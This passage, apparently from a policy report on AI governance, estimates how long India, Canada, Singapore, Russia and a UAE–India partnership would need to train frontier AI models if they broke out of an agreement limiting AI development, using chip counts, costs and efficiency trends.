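The government has chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, eight of them for small language models. It promised one of the chosen developers, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months. Running continuously at 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, slightly more than it took to train GPT-4 and a twentieth of what it took to train Grok 4. Indian teams therefore have experience training models, but at a much smaller scale than the frontier, which again suggests they would need one to two years of preparation.

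Many of the people who could shorten that period live abroad. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), an earlier study of authors at the NeurIPS conference, found that about a fifth of those with an Indian first degree stayed in India to work or study, up from almost none in 2019. The figure covers people who studied in India, a group that largely overlaps with people born there.

Researchers and engineers in Bengaluru and other Indian cities work for Google, Microsoft and other foreign companies. Some of them may know more about frontier training than the staff of any Indian developer. They would lose access to their employers' chips and code as soon as a breakout began, but would keep what they had learned.

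### How long India would need

In the first case, suppliers sell India as many chips as it wants, which could happen if India never joined the agreement or if nobody yet knew it was breaking out. India buys one million H100e. It takes 24 months to build the site, three to install the chips and 9.5 to complete a run of 10^28 operations. India prepares a team during construction, so this adds no time, and the total is about 37 months.

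At Stargate UAE's price, the site would cost $15 billion to $30 billion, or roughly 12 to 25 times the Mission's five-year budget of about $1.2 billion. India's government could afford this if it considered the project vital, and companies such as Reliance might pay for part of it. If an Indian company had already finished a site of this size, the team would become the binding input and India could save about a year.

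Without new chips, India would depend on the chips it already has and on better training methods. It won't be able to make its own AI chips soon. The government has backed 12 semiconductor projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees, according to Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026). But the main planned chip factory, run by Tata, will use 28-nanometre technology, which TSMC reached in 2011, and older processes.

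The next table shows how much improvements in methods could help. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The other rows without chip sales assume that preparing a team takes 18 months if methods don't improve. If methods do improve, those rows assume that the state stops research and starts the run at the best moment.

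| India's chips | Methods don't improve | 1.5-fold a year | 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100e, freely sold | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 100,000 H100e, no sales | 9 years | 5.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 40,000 H100e, no sales | 21 years | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |

India would need two and a half to three years if chips were freely sold. Under a chip embargo, five to eight years seems more likely than the figures on the right, since India probably couldn't match past rates of progress. But if someone published or leaked the better methods, the embargo might delay India by less than two years.

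India can currently buy chips more easily than several of its neighbours. It isn't among the five countries that need new American licences, and the November rule formally repealed the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to most of the world (which never took effect), as the Korean report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (iNews24, 2026) explains.

### Canada, Singapore and Russia

**Canada** has electricity, good access to American chips and a developer of large language models, Cohere, but it lacks money on the necessary scale. In 2024 the government set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars (about $1.4 billion) for AI computing. At Stargate UAE's price, this would buy 47 megawatts and 47,000 to 95,000 H100e, which would take 8 to 17 years to perform 10^28 operations.

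**Singapore** has the money but little land or electricity. It stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019 because they used so much electricity, and in 2024 it planned at least another 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity. That would support 300,000 to 600,000 H100e, but it is about half the power of Microsoft's Atlanta site. The new American licence requirement is a second obstacle.

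**Russia** has plenty of gas and experienced programmers, but Western governments have blocked sales of advanced chips to it since 2022. Russia's most powerful listed supercomputer in 2021, owned by the internet company Yandex, had 1,592 A100s, or about 500 H100e. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take that machine more than three years. Russia has probably smuggled in more chips since then, so 500 H100e is a minimum for the country, but a frontier run would need hundreds of times as many.

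### When these states matter to an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they could ignore most of the states above for the first year. Over a longer period, the Gulf states could matter as hosts for data centres. Baker Institute (2026) argues that they already play a major role in AI. Local opposition in the United States also gives American companies a growing reason to build there. In a Gallup poll cited by AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area.

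Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the Abu Dhabi campus will hold 20 million H100e in 2030, more than half the estimated American stock at the end of 2026. If an agreement counted only chips on each party's own soil, American companies could keep that many in Abu Dhabi without their counting toward the limit. The agreement could count them as American, but inspectors would still need the UAE's permission to enter, so the UAE should sign too. The campus's first 200 megawatts would hold only about 1 percent as many chips as the United States has, so negotiators have some time to settle the rules.

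Washington also has to decide which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Egan would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies. Local staff would learn less about training at a site used only to answer users' questions, but the site would still contain useful chips. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* expects the Gulf and America to depend on each other unequally, with the Gulf helping America expand and America supplying the technology. The imbalance could shrink as more chips arrive, since the host country would physically possess them.

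India would matter more if it stayed outside an agreement to pause frontier development and caught up later. Suppose the leading powers froze their models at the level that now takes 10^28 operations to train, while the compute needed to reach that level kept halving every eight months. After two years, reaching it would take 1.25 × 10^27 operations, which the IndiaAI Mission's 40,000 H100e could perform in two and a half years. After four years, it would take 1.6 × 10^26, which the same chips could perform in under four months. A pause would probably slow the halving, but an agreement meant to last several years would still have to include India or limit its chips. India would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as access to the leading models.

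### Two weak states together

A partner can supply the missing input. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI computing together, and Canada's electricity would fit well with American chips. Partnerships like that strengthen states that are already strong. A partnership between the UAE and India would combine the UAE's chips and power with India's talent. If a site in the UAE were seized and its American staff left, Indian engineers could also keep it running.

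In this example, the UAE captures all 326,000 H100e, and India's 40,000 are counted only when it works alone. The preparation times are invented, with India's set shorter because it can draw on more engineers.

| Run of 10^27 operations | Preparation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE alone | 24 months | 3 months | 27 months |
| India alone | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Together | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months |

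Together, the UAE and India would finish a year sooner than the UAE could alone and 21 months sooner than India could alone. More than three million Indians already live in the UAE, so the arrival of a few hundred engineers might not attract attention. Inspectors who judged each country separately would overestimate how much time they had.

The partnership would help less with a run of 10^28 operations, cutting the UAE's time from 53 months to 41, because the run itself would take 29 months and India has few chips to add. If the UAE captured none of the American-run chips, even the smaller run would take the two countries 23 months. Both would also lose future deliveries from Nvidia, and India would be risking a much larger economy than the UAE's for a model that American developers had already surpassed.
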